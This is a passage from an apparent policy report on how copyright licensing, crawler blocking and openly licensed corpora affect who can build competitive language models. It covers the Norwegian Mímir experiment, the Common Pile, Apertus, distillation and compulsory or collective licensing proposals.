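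The change hardly matters for English as a whole, because state media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. A similar withdrawal would matter much more in a language where public broadcasters supply 7% of the pages. FineWeb-2 ends in mid-2024, so it can't show whether such a withdrawal has happened.

Systems that retrieve web pages can also give distorted answers when they depend on one government's media. Li's team asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, in the languages of the countries that claimed it. A model's answers differed more between languages when it could read only media from the country associated with the question's language than when it could read media from all the claimants. Mixing the sources did not make the answers more accurate. However, the models are old, and the team measured accuracy as agreement with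 Wikipedia, which is itself a contestable standard for disputed borders.

### The Norwegian experiment

Norway has run the most direct test of how much publishers' text contributes to language models in a smaller language. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights holders asked for compensation if developers trained models on their work. The culture ministry told the National Library to find out how much that work contributed to the models, and the library set up the Mímir project with two universities. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

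Few countries could have run this experiment. Norway's National Library has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. Rights holders let the researchers use copyrighted material for this study only.

The team built two corpora. The base corpus had 40.1 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, and books and newspapers that were in the public domain or that existing agreements covered. The extended corpus had 82.1 billion words, including 18.1 billion from protected books and 9.1 billion from protected newspapers. The team then trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each:

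- Four core models trained for 64,000 steps, about 270 billion tokens. Two learned from scratch, one on each corpus. The other two started from the weights of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model that had learned mainly from English.
- Nine models continued from the from-scratch base model for another 10,000 steps, each on a different selection of protected text, such as newspapers or fiction.
- The last four were the core models with extra training on nearly 5,000 written instructions and answers.

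All the models took 28 Norwegian tests, which the team grouped into nine skills. A model's total is the sum of its scores for the nine skills, each out of 100.

| Model | Total score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, base corpus | 413.98 | |
| From scratch, extended corpus | 441.83 | +6.73% |
| Base model, then non-fiction and newspapers | 440.97 | +6.52% |
| Base model, then newspapers | 440.35 | +6.37% |
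| Base model, then all books | 427.30 | +3.22% |
| Base model, then fiction | 408.20 | −1.40% |
| From Mistral, base corpus | 480.28 | |
| From Mistral, extended corpus | 482.98 | +0.56% |

Newspapers seem to have been the most valuable material, since they brought almost the whole gain with a third of the protected words. The score for Norwegian grammar and idiom rose from 38.3 to 58.2, and the score for translation from 41.6 to 52.9, while world knowledge barely moved (41.1 to 41.6). The score for fairness and truthfulness fell from 53.5 to 48.0. The experiment suggests that edited text teaches a model to write better Norwegian, but it doesn't show that newspapers make a model's statements about Norway more accurate.

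Training on fiction lowered the model's total score but made its writing more varied. The tests did not cover creative writing, where novels might help most, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for tests that do.

Two features of the design probably inflate the gains. Besides the protected text, the extended corpus has about 15 billion more words of other text than the base corpus, mainly because the team added foreign-language text to keep the balance between languages. The 6.73% gain therefore reflects the whole larger corpus, not just the protected text. The models trained on newspapers or books were also trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model. A control model trained for those extra steps on more base text would have shown how much of the 6.37% gain came from the newspapers.

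### Why Mistral's weights mattered more

Starting from Mistral raised the total score far more than adding any Norwegian text did. The original Mistral model, with no training by the Norwegian team, scored 448.01, higher than the best model trained from scratch. In the models built on Mistral, adding the protected books and newspapers raised the total by less than three points and lowered the world knowledge score from 53.3 to 51.5. After training on instructions, the two Mistral-based models scored almost the same, at 503.4 and 503.9.

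De la Rosa's team offers two explanations. Mistral had already been trained on a great deal of text, so more text of any kind might add little to a model of that size. Or its original corpus might have contained similar material, perhaps some of the same works, so the "base" model had already benefited from copyrighted text. Mistral's developer has not disclosed the corpus, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers regret not having used a model with fully documented training data.

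If quantity is the explanation, a small country can make up for lacking access to newspaper text by starting from a foreign open-weight model. If the foreign model learned from similar protected text, the newspapers still contributed, but their publishers went unpaid. Either way, the country depends on a company elsewhere continuing to release good models. Other languages may also gain less from starting with a foreign model than Norwegian, which is closely related to English and has large neighbours in Swedish and Danish.

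The experiment also reduced the data available for release. The team had permission to publish the base corpus and its models, and planned to do so. After the researchers told their partners the results, some rights holders asked to reinterpret the agreements, and the team had to leave out newspapers containing around a billion words. It trained new models without the newspapers and says they perform on par with the originals.

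That result is reassuring about the loss of about 2.5% of a corpus, but it is weak evidence about the effect of losing all newspapers, since most of the base corpus's 3.3 billion newspaper words remained. The rights holders' reaction may matter more. Measuring the value of their text gave them a reason to withhold it, and other publishers may do the same if similar studies find their work valuable.

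### Where the licence money goes

The largest known payments go to sellers that publish mainly in English. All seven text deals with reported prices, from News Corp to HarperCollins, are with such sellers. The same is true of a newer contract under which Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year, which Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. Le Monde and the German publisher Axel Springer also have deals, but there seems to be no public breakdown of licence spending by language.

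Small languages would probably get little because they have few speakers. Suppose better text in a language is worth 10 cents per speaker per year to a developer. The developer could then pay up to $21.5 million a year for Brazilian Portuguese, $1.3 million for Kinyarwanda and $37,000 for Icelandic, shared among all the publishers in each language. If each contract cost $10,000 to negotiate, a single agreement would use more than a quarter of the Icelandic budget. Icelanders are richer than Rwandans and may be worth more to a developer, which would help Icelandic publishers and hurt Rwandan ones.

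Licensing money can reach a middle-income country, as it has in Brazil. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its first media partnership there, with the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* and the web portal UOL. The deal ended a lawsuit that Folha had filed in 2025 because OpenAI used its articles without permission or payment, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*. The parties did not disclose the price. Folha had announced a separate deal with Google shortly before.

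Folha had advantages that few publishers in poorer countries share. It is a leading newspaper in a language with more than 200 million speakers in Brazil alone, and it could afford to sue. ChatGPT summarises current news from the two outlets and links to the originals, so the known purpose of the deal is retrieval. The deal is therefore weak evidence that developers will pay for training text in Portuguese, and even weaker evidence that they will pay for it in languages with fewer speakers.

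### Fewer blocks in poorer countries

News sites in poorer countries appear to block crawlers much less often than American ones, based on the available counts. If they blocked as often, their languages would lose text that is already scarce. Fletcher checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 79% of the American sources blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Outlets in the global North generally blocked more often than those in the global South.

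*The Protocol Gap* found that only 7.2% of Brazilian news websites blocked at least one AI crawler in November 2025. A South African edition of the study found that 30.4% of 263 sites did so, almost unchanged from 29.7% in December 2025 (Davis, 2026, *'Extraction without compensation'*).

| Sites counted | Date | Crawler blocked | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 leading US news sources (Fletcher) | End of 2023 | OpenAI | 79% |
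| 15 leading sources each in Mexico and Poland (Fletcher) | End of 2023 | OpenAI | 20% |
| Brazilian news sites (*The Protocol Gap*) | November 2025 | Any AI crawler | 7.2% |
| South African news sites (Davis) | 2026 | Any AI crawler | 30.4% |

Both rates are far below the 79% that Tobitt reported for leading British and American sites. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* presents the South African rate as barely half that of the global North in 2023. The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The American figures cover only leading sites, while the South African and Brazilian counts include many small ones, and large publishers block more often almost everywhere. A fair comparison would need the leading sites in each country, as in Fletcher's study, but his national samples are so small that 20% means three sites.

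Opt-outs had a similar effect on the training data for Apertus, removing about twice as large a share of the English text as of the text in other languages. The average for the other languages could hide heavy losses in some of them. A low opt-out rate can also rise quickly when a hosting company changes its defaults, as happened with Czech online shops.

The South African report found that mainly large, well-resourced publishers block crawlers, while small, community and vernacular outlets mostly do not. It attributes the difference partly to technical skill and partly to how much each outlet depends on Google for readers. Text in South Africa's less widely published languages may therefore remain easier to collect than journalism from the country's biggest newsrooms, because the smaller outlets that publish it are less able to block crawlers.

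### Exclusion and extraction

People who worry about small languages disagree about which of two outcomes is worse. Some fear that if little text is available, AI systems will work badly in a language and its speakers will have to use English or go without, which is a reason to keep sites open. Others fear that foreign companies will take a community's words without asking, build a product and sell it back, which is a reason to give the community control.

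Good evidence supports the concern about exclusion, since translation quality closely follows the amount of text. A newspaper owns its articles, but when it blocks crawlers in a language with few other publishers, everyone who uses AI in that language may get slightly worse service without having a say in the decision. The Norwegian results limit this argument, because a good existing model can replace much of what local text contributes.

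A finding by South Africa's Competition Commission supports the concern about extraction. In November 2025, it concluded that AI systems had collected journalism without compensation. Chatbots also send news sites few readers in return. Between January and May 2025, popular chatbots referred just under two million visits to 222 South African news sites, according to commission figures cited by Davis. That was less than 1% of the 256 million visits to chatbots in the same period. The commission ordered companies including Google and OpenAI to train publishers in how to use AI controls and opt-outs. This training would help outlets refuse to let AI companies use their work, but it does not pay them, and if many refused, the risk of exclusion would grow.

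Some projects try to collect more text without taking it from anyone. Common Crawl invites speakers to suggest sites in their languages for its crawler to visit, because it regards a language and the content written in it as belonging to the language's community. Vaughan, an engineer there, reported that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 web addresses. These suggestions can correct some of the crawl's bias towards English, but they can't add text that nobody has put online, and the people who suggest a site don't necessarily own it.

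Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept control of the language data it collected. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days, which it used to build its own speech recognition system. It did not release the recordings openly. Its licence treats the broadcaster as a guardian of the data and requires projects that use the data to benefit Māori people. The recordings are speech rather than web text, but the same terms could apply to a newspaper archive or a collection of stories.

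This approach addresses both concerns, because the community gets working technology and decides who else may use the data. The drawback is that fewer outside developers will support the language, because each one needs permission. But unlike a flat annual fee, the approach does not have to favour the richest developers. A community can let a local start-up or university use its text for free, and charge or refuse a multinational company.

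## Can developers without licences still build competitive models?

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. But the open-weight model's developer is well funded, and nobody has established that the developer respects opt-outs. Models trained only on text that anyone may reuse are much further behind. They were also trained with far less computing power, so their scores are a poor measure of how much the missing text would have helped.

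### The Common Pile and its Comma models

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can perform well when trained only on public domain and openly licensed text. This rule is much stricter than respecting opt-outs. It excludes almost every newspaper and personal blog, even those whose owners have never objected to AI training. It also excludes pages under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use.

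The Common Pile contains 7.6 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including code, patents, research papers, court opinions, old books, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Filtering and deduplication reduced it to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, about a third the size of FineWeb-Edu.

Ordinary web pages were the hardest to include, because a free licence on a page may cover only a photograph while the text remains under normal copyright. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. After filtering, only 58 gigabytes remained. Openly licensed news sites added a quarter of a gigabyte, or about 60 million tokens.

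Patents made up 36% of the filtered text, but the largest sources were not the best ones, so the team used only a quarter of the patents, which reduced their share of the training mix to 4%. The team repeated many of the better sources six times to reach a trillion tokens.

The team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. Over seven tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the Common Pile mix averaged 39.2, compared with 42.4 for FineWeb and 35.7 for Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores. The paper reports higher averages, apparently because it includes an eighth test.) The Common Pile model matched the FineWeb model on science questions and slightly beat it on MMLU, but scored 39.9 to FineWeb's 48.2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

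Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Few such sites opt out of AI training, so much of the shortfall probably comes from requiring open licences. A developer that merely respected opt-outs would avoid that part of it.

The team then trained two larger models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, and compared them with models that had about the same number of parameters and training tokens but used unlicensed text. The table also includes Qwen3 8B, a newer model with a far larger training budget. The averages without coding are calculated from the paper's scores.

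| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average without the two coding tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 42.4 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 34.8 |
| MPT 7B | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 | 30.2 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 48.5 |
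| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 |

Comma's lead over both Llama models depends on the coding tests. Without those tests, it falls behind by 1 to 1.5 points, though it stays ahead on MMLU. This is still a good result for a corpus with so little web text. But none of the tests measures knowledge of recent news, where Comma should be weakest because it was trained on only 60 million tokens of news.

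### Common Corpus

Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, is about as large as the Common Pile (7.4 terabytes) but covers more languages and so has much less English. Kandpal and colleagues also question some of its licensing, since it draws on OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that they left out of the Common Pile because its licence information is unreliable.

*Common Corpus* (2025) reports results for models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. In one test, XStoryCloze, a model chooses between two endings for a short story, so guessing would score 50%. The larger model averaged 52.6% across 13 languages, compared with 59.4% for Google's Gemma 3 1B, 56.9% for the somewhat larger XGLM and 51.7% for OLMo 1B. OLMo scored far higher than the 1.2-billion-parameter model in English (70.4% to 61.7%) but lower in most other languages.

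These models are too small to show much about competition. The larger one did no better than guessing in several languages. The comparison does not isolate the effect of licensing either, because the models also differ in their training budgets and mix of languages.

### Apertus

Apertus is closer to the case of an ordinary developer that obeys opt-outs. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. According to the launch page, *Apertus*, its corpus contains publicly available data except the old and new pages of sites that had opted out. Copyrighted pages from sites that had not objected could remain in the corpus.

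That rule leaves far more text than open licensing does. The built-in instructions that LM Studio publishes for Apertus 1.5, the July 2026 update, mention up to 19 trillion tokens, about 60% of them English. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that the update trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more. The first release therefore probably used about 15 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many as the filtered Common Pile contains.

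The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, describes Apertus as competitive with the top open models of the same two sizes. This is a much lower standard than matching frontier models. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

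Apertus shows that a publicly funded team can respect opt-outs and still find enough text for a full-scale training run. According to LM Studio, the training used 4,096 GPUs (the chips used for training) over six months. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, running them all continuously would have cost about $36 million, more than the annual budget of many smaller developers.

### How much of the distance is compute?

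A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-2T | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | about 17 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3 used about 20 times as much compute as Comma v0.1-2T, which could explain much of its 14-point lead. In the controlled test, where every model had the same compute, switching from FineWeb to the Common Pile mix lowered scores by only about 3 points. The two gaps come from different tests and model sizes, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of compute.

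More compute alone would not have solved Comma's problem either. To train on 36 trillion tokens, the team would have needed 78 passes through the filtered Common Pile. The team had already repeated some sources up to 16 times for the longer run and thinks this probably held the model back. A developer restricted to openly licensed text therefore has too little text to make full use of more compute. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of their collection dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is growing, but it would have to grow many times over to support training on that scale.

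Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. The larger Apertus model used about a fourteenth of 10²⁶. If some leading Claude models needed only 3 × 10²⁵, they used about four or five times as much compute as Apertus. In that case, the size of the final training run may explain less of Apertus's distance from the frontier than algorithms, later stages of training and preliminary experiments do. The missing 8% of English text could also have contributed, but the small compliance gap that Fan's team measured gives little reason to think it was a major cause.

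### Building on an open-weight model

The simplest option for a developer without a large corpus is to start from a model that someone else has trained on one. The developer downloads the parameters and continues training on its own text, as the Norwegian researchers did with Mistral. Singapore's SEA-LION project has also used this method to adapt Apertus and other models to Southeast Asian languages. This saves the developer most of the cost of crawling and pretraining, but it inherits the original model's gaps and biases, and any legal doubts about its data.

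The best open-weight models are close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

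Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the average lag in early 2026 at four months. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on another index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. The lag is longer if unreleased models count, since by November Anthropic had an internal model well ahead of Fable 5.2.

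Kimi does not show that a small developer can succeed with compliant data. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives its size as 3 trillion parameters, over 40 times that of the larger Apertus model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot announced the model in a launch post rather than a technical report. It is not established what text the model was trained on or whether Moonshot excluded sites that had opted out. Ergo is no better an example, since Amazon buys licences.

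Kimi does show that high-quality base models are available to other developers. K3.1 Pro was made by further training the earlier Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Few small firms could repeat this at the same scale, because the model would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory even with each parameter compressed to half a byte. Small firms can instead adapt smaller open models or pay to use the large one, which Willison lists at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

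This substitute also depends on companies that may stop releasing their models. A newcomer that builds on Kimi can compete in selling applications, but that does not make it an independent maker of frontier models.

### Synthetic text

Developers can use a language model to write training text, for example by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers or explaining the same proof in five ways. This adds quantity and variety where real text is scarce, but it cannot supply facts missing from both the model and its source material, such as those reported only in a newspaper the developer has no licence to use.

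Synthetic text also reproduces the errors and tendencies of the model that generated it, and possibly some of its legal problems. The Common Pile team left such text out because it is legally unsettled whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. However, the team transcribed YouTube videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which was trained on audio collected from the internet that did not meet the corpus's own licensing standard.

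Synthetic text might expand a limited corpus, but how far is an open question. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say the leading companies use it widely, but they did not test whether it can expand a corpus without making models worse. If it can, developers could partly make up for a shortage of web text with compute. That would help small developers who can't afford licences, but generating trillions of tokens is expensive, so rich developers would gain another advantage.

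### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or, if the teacher's parameters are available, from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Either way, the teacher's outputs replace much of the costly search for good examples. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models that demonstrate distillation and a method of compressing models.

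Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can pass on some of the benefits of a licence to a developer without one. If a developer pays for a medical publisher's archive and trains a model on it, a rival that asks that model 100,000 medical questions and trains on the answers may gain some of the archive's facts without paying the publisher. The rival gets only what its questions draw out, along with the original model's mistakes, and the model's owner can try to prevent the copying by contract or by closing accounts.

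The choice of teacher model therefore matters. One possible teacher is Apertus, whose developers excluded opted-out sites from its training data. If the teacher is a closed model, the student's developer can't inspect the teacher's training data and so can't truthfully promise publishers that their work played no part.

### Better filtering

The public record suggests that filtering, which selects better data instead of adding more, has been very effective. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of yearly training recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users recommended. The newest ones draw on scrapes of the whole web and use classifiers trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

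At the largest compute budget tested, a developer using the 2025 data could reach the same test scores with a twelfth of the compute needed with the 2019 data. Better model designs and training methods made training 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone could download these datasets, so the gains from better data did not depend on licence deals, and most of the crawler blocking during this period did not prevent them.

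The result may not hold for large models. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, whereas a large model may do better with a bigger, less selective corpus than with many passes through a small one. Their tests were also relatively easy and mostly multiple-choice. A filter can also select only from pages the developer already has.

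### Commissioned expert data

A developer can also pay doctors, lawyers or programmers to write new material, such as difficult problems with worked solutions. The new material replaces specialist text that is closed or was never on the web, and the developer can obtain clear rights to it. The experts still draw on what they have read, but copyright does not cover facts, and the experts can explain those facts in their own words.

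The drawback of commissioning text from experts is the price. If an expert wrote 1,000 words (about 1,300 tokens) an hour for $50, a billion tokens would cost about $38 million, the same as licensing a billion tokens of HarperCollins books at the reported rate. The hourly figures are hypothetical and probably optimistic for careful work, but even at this price nobody could afford to commission a pretraining corpus.

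Small amounts of data can still be valuable later in training. In the Norwegian experiment, the written instructions and answers raised the total scores of the Mistral-based models by 21 to 23 points, far more than the protected books and newspapers had. The models probably learned how to respond to test questions rather than new facts about Norway, but that skill is a large part of quality for many commercial products.

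### Data, compute, talent and algorithms

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the disclosure about Claude's training compute in a post on X, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses how to limit the pace of AI progress, not access to data, but it bears on what a newcomer needs most. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan attributes the low compute figures to algorithmic progress, which he argues has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run.

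The case for concern about licence fees depends partly on whether they are compared with the cost of the final training run or with a developer's total spending on compute. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and $2 an hour per GPU, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, close to the $126 million a year for the three text licences in the earlier example. If leading models need much less compute than this, licences would be expensive relative to the final run, but still much smaller than the developer's total spending on compute.

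Kaplan's figures also show how much models can improve without better pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This relies heavily on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a newspaper archive is of little use.

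Pretraining still matters. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, while its index scores kept rising. It is unclear from these figures whether better text, larger models or better methods caused the fall, let alone whether licensed text did.

Patel and Han's finding that data mattered more than model design can be reconciled with Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms if better ways of selecting and cleaning text count as algorithms, as they do in many estimates of efficiency. Kaplan contrasts algorithms with training compute, while Patel and Han hold compute fixed and separate data from the rest. In either case, the important factor is skill in preparing data, which is different from permission to use a particular publisher's articles.

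The importance of talent is harder to judge because there seems to be no comparable measurement of it. The Common Pile took 27 authors from more than a dozen institutions, whose work included selecting over 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. Patel and Han describe much of the research on model design as removing obstacles to larger training runs, such as calculations that become unstable. A newcomer with a licence but no engineers who can remove such obstacles would gain little from the licensed text.

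Total compute and the skill to use it probably matter more for general ability than licensed web text. The reverse could be true for a product that answers questions about local news or specialist medicine, where the right source may have no substitute.

User data is a further advantage that licences do not provide. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead through reinforcement learning based directly on feedback from their users. A developer with few users could not make up for the lack of such feedback by licensing newspaper articles.

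### What would show that data kept a competitor out

Open-weight models caught up with closed ones after sites began to block crawlers in mid-2023, which suggests that access to web text does not decide who can compete. On a combined score calculated by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, the largest Llama 2 model reached 39.9 in 2023, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o.

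New developers also kept entering. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten model releases from January and February 2026, including a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee AI, a little-known American start-up. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models but describes the open-weight market as far more crowded, with users concentrated on a few developers.

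These outcomes are good evidence that closed websites have not yet shut newcomers out of the market, but weaker evidence that closure does no harm. Developers still had old copies of closed sites, some may have ignored opt-outs, and much larger budgets could have hidden a disadvantage in data. The record also leaves out companies that never started because they expected to need licences.

A low score for a small compliant model would not prove that a lack of licences shut its developer out either, since a lack of compute or experience could also explain it. The most convincing case would be a developer that had the money, chips and staff to build a competitive model, asked for licences on ordinary terms, and gave up or lost its customers because publishers refused or charged too much. Internal documents or testimony would have to show that it failed because it lacked the text. The closest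 example is Thomson Reuters' refusal to grant Ross a licence, but Ross was building a specialised legal search engine and had a free alternative.

An experiment like Fan's could supply the technical half of the proof if it used much larger models, compared training data with and without licensed text, and tested both general skills and facts found mainly on closed sites. The difference would matter for competition only if it were large enough to make customers switch even after the weaker model had every affordable substitute, including search.

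## What could widen access, and who would pay for it?

A legal exception for training would be the cheapest reform for small developers, but creators would receive nothing. Under a compulsory licence, owners would have to allow training in return for a fee. If the fee depended on the developer's revenue, the licence could provide income for creators and still cost a small developer little. India proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025 but has made little visible progress since. A voluntary collective licence gained its first commercial customer in November 2026, for AI search rather than training.

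| Proposal | Small developer's costs | Creators' income | Text available for training | Real case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for training | No fee | None from training | Any page a crawler can reach | UK government backed away in March |
| Compulsory licence, fee tied to revenue | Low while revenue is low | Grows with AI revenue | Any work the developer can lawfully access | India's compulsory licence, stalled |
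| Voluntary collective licence | One contract instead of thousands | Whatever the group can negotiate | Members' work only | Yahoo's licence, for search |
| Exception for research | No fee, but research only | None | Any work the researchers can lawfully access | In force in the EU |
| Duty to license on equal terms | No refusals, but perhaps a high fee | Close to today's | The same for every buyer that can pay | US music licensing |
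| Publicly funded corpus | None | Whatever the state pays | Whatever owners let the state release | Norway's corpus, minus some newspapers |

### Exceptions for training and research

In December 2024, the UK government said it favoured letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, much as the EU does. About 1,000 British artists protested with a silent album. In March 2026 the government backtracked, according to a BBC report cited by Jurcys and Fenwick. The same week, the White House sided with developers, telling Congress that training is fair use, that the courts should settle the matter and that voluntary licensing was worth exploring. A bipartisan Senate bill would instead make developers liable for training on copyrighted works without the owners' consent.

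A copyright exception would help small developers most by removing the risk of a lawsuit they can't afford to defend. It would not give them access to sites that block crawlers, and neither would a fair use ruling in OpenAI's favor.

The EU's research exception has the same limit, because researchers still need lawful access, such as through a subscription. It also does little for competition, because a university that trains a model under the exception may lose the protection if it then sells the model.

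### India's compulsory licence

A committee led by India's industry department proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, in return for royalties set by law. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, calls this a mandatory blanket licence. The committee finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. By October 2026 it had not prepared the second paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

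In July 2026, the Delhi High Court weakened the case for paying at all when it refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. The court found provisionally that the training fell within an existing copyright exception. The judge added that needing licences from multiple sources would make language models "economically unviable". That is a good argument against thousands of separate contracts, but a single blanket licence would avoid the problem. The provisional finding is a greater obstacle to the committee's plan, because developers will resist paying for something they may already be allowed to do for free.

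Other critics object to wider copyright in general. The India Forum's *India's Intellectual Property Policy Needs Evidence, Not Faith* (2026) argues that India is extending copyright without evidence, and that this raises the cost of access and curbs competition.

A study published by the European Parliament (2025) was more favourable to compulsory licensing. In its economic model, a licence with a regulator-set rate did better than the other realistic options under most of the assumptions tested. Relying only on the licensing market risked high negotiating costs and too little training data. The study also found that AI users, not AI companies, would bear most of the cost of royalties.

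Parliament itself took a milder position in a resolution of 10 March 2026, which Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) describes. The resolution urges the European Commission to support voluntary collective licences and require full transparency about training data. If a developer failed to disclose its data, courts would presume infringement unless the developer proved otherwise. The resolution does not bind the Commission. A transparency rule would be easier to meet for teams that already publish their corpora, such as the one behind FineWeb, than for companies that keep theirs secret.

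The effect of a compulsory licence on small developers would depend on how the fee is set. The three developers in the earlier example had annual revenues of $20 billion, $500 million and $20 million. A hypothetical royalty of 5% of revenue would cost them $1 billion, $25 million and $1 million, whereas the three flat fees in that example cost each developer $126 million in total.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as AI revenue at a company like Google, which sells AI together with search and cloud computing. A compulsory licence limited to lawfully accessible works would not require a newspaper to let crawlers in. To reopen closed sites, the law would also have to require owners to deliver the text.

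### The licence Yahoo joined

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), formerly RSL, offers publishers' work under a single blanket licence. *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) reports that the ILC is a non-profit with more than 3,000 media brands and publishers. In November 2026, Yahoo became the ILC's first commercial licensee, for its AI search engine, Scout.

Yahoo pays an AI content licensing collective a fee tied to revenue, though Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, could not learn the amount. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, told her that the arrangement lets new companies in because they pay little until they earn more. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* similarly suggests that such schemes could pay journalists without making licence fees another barrier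 to entry.

The collective divides the money among publishers based on how much of their content the AI system uses and whether it credits them. An agency earns more when an answer displays its election results and names it than when the system only checks a fact against its report, according to the passage Deck (2026) quotes in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*.

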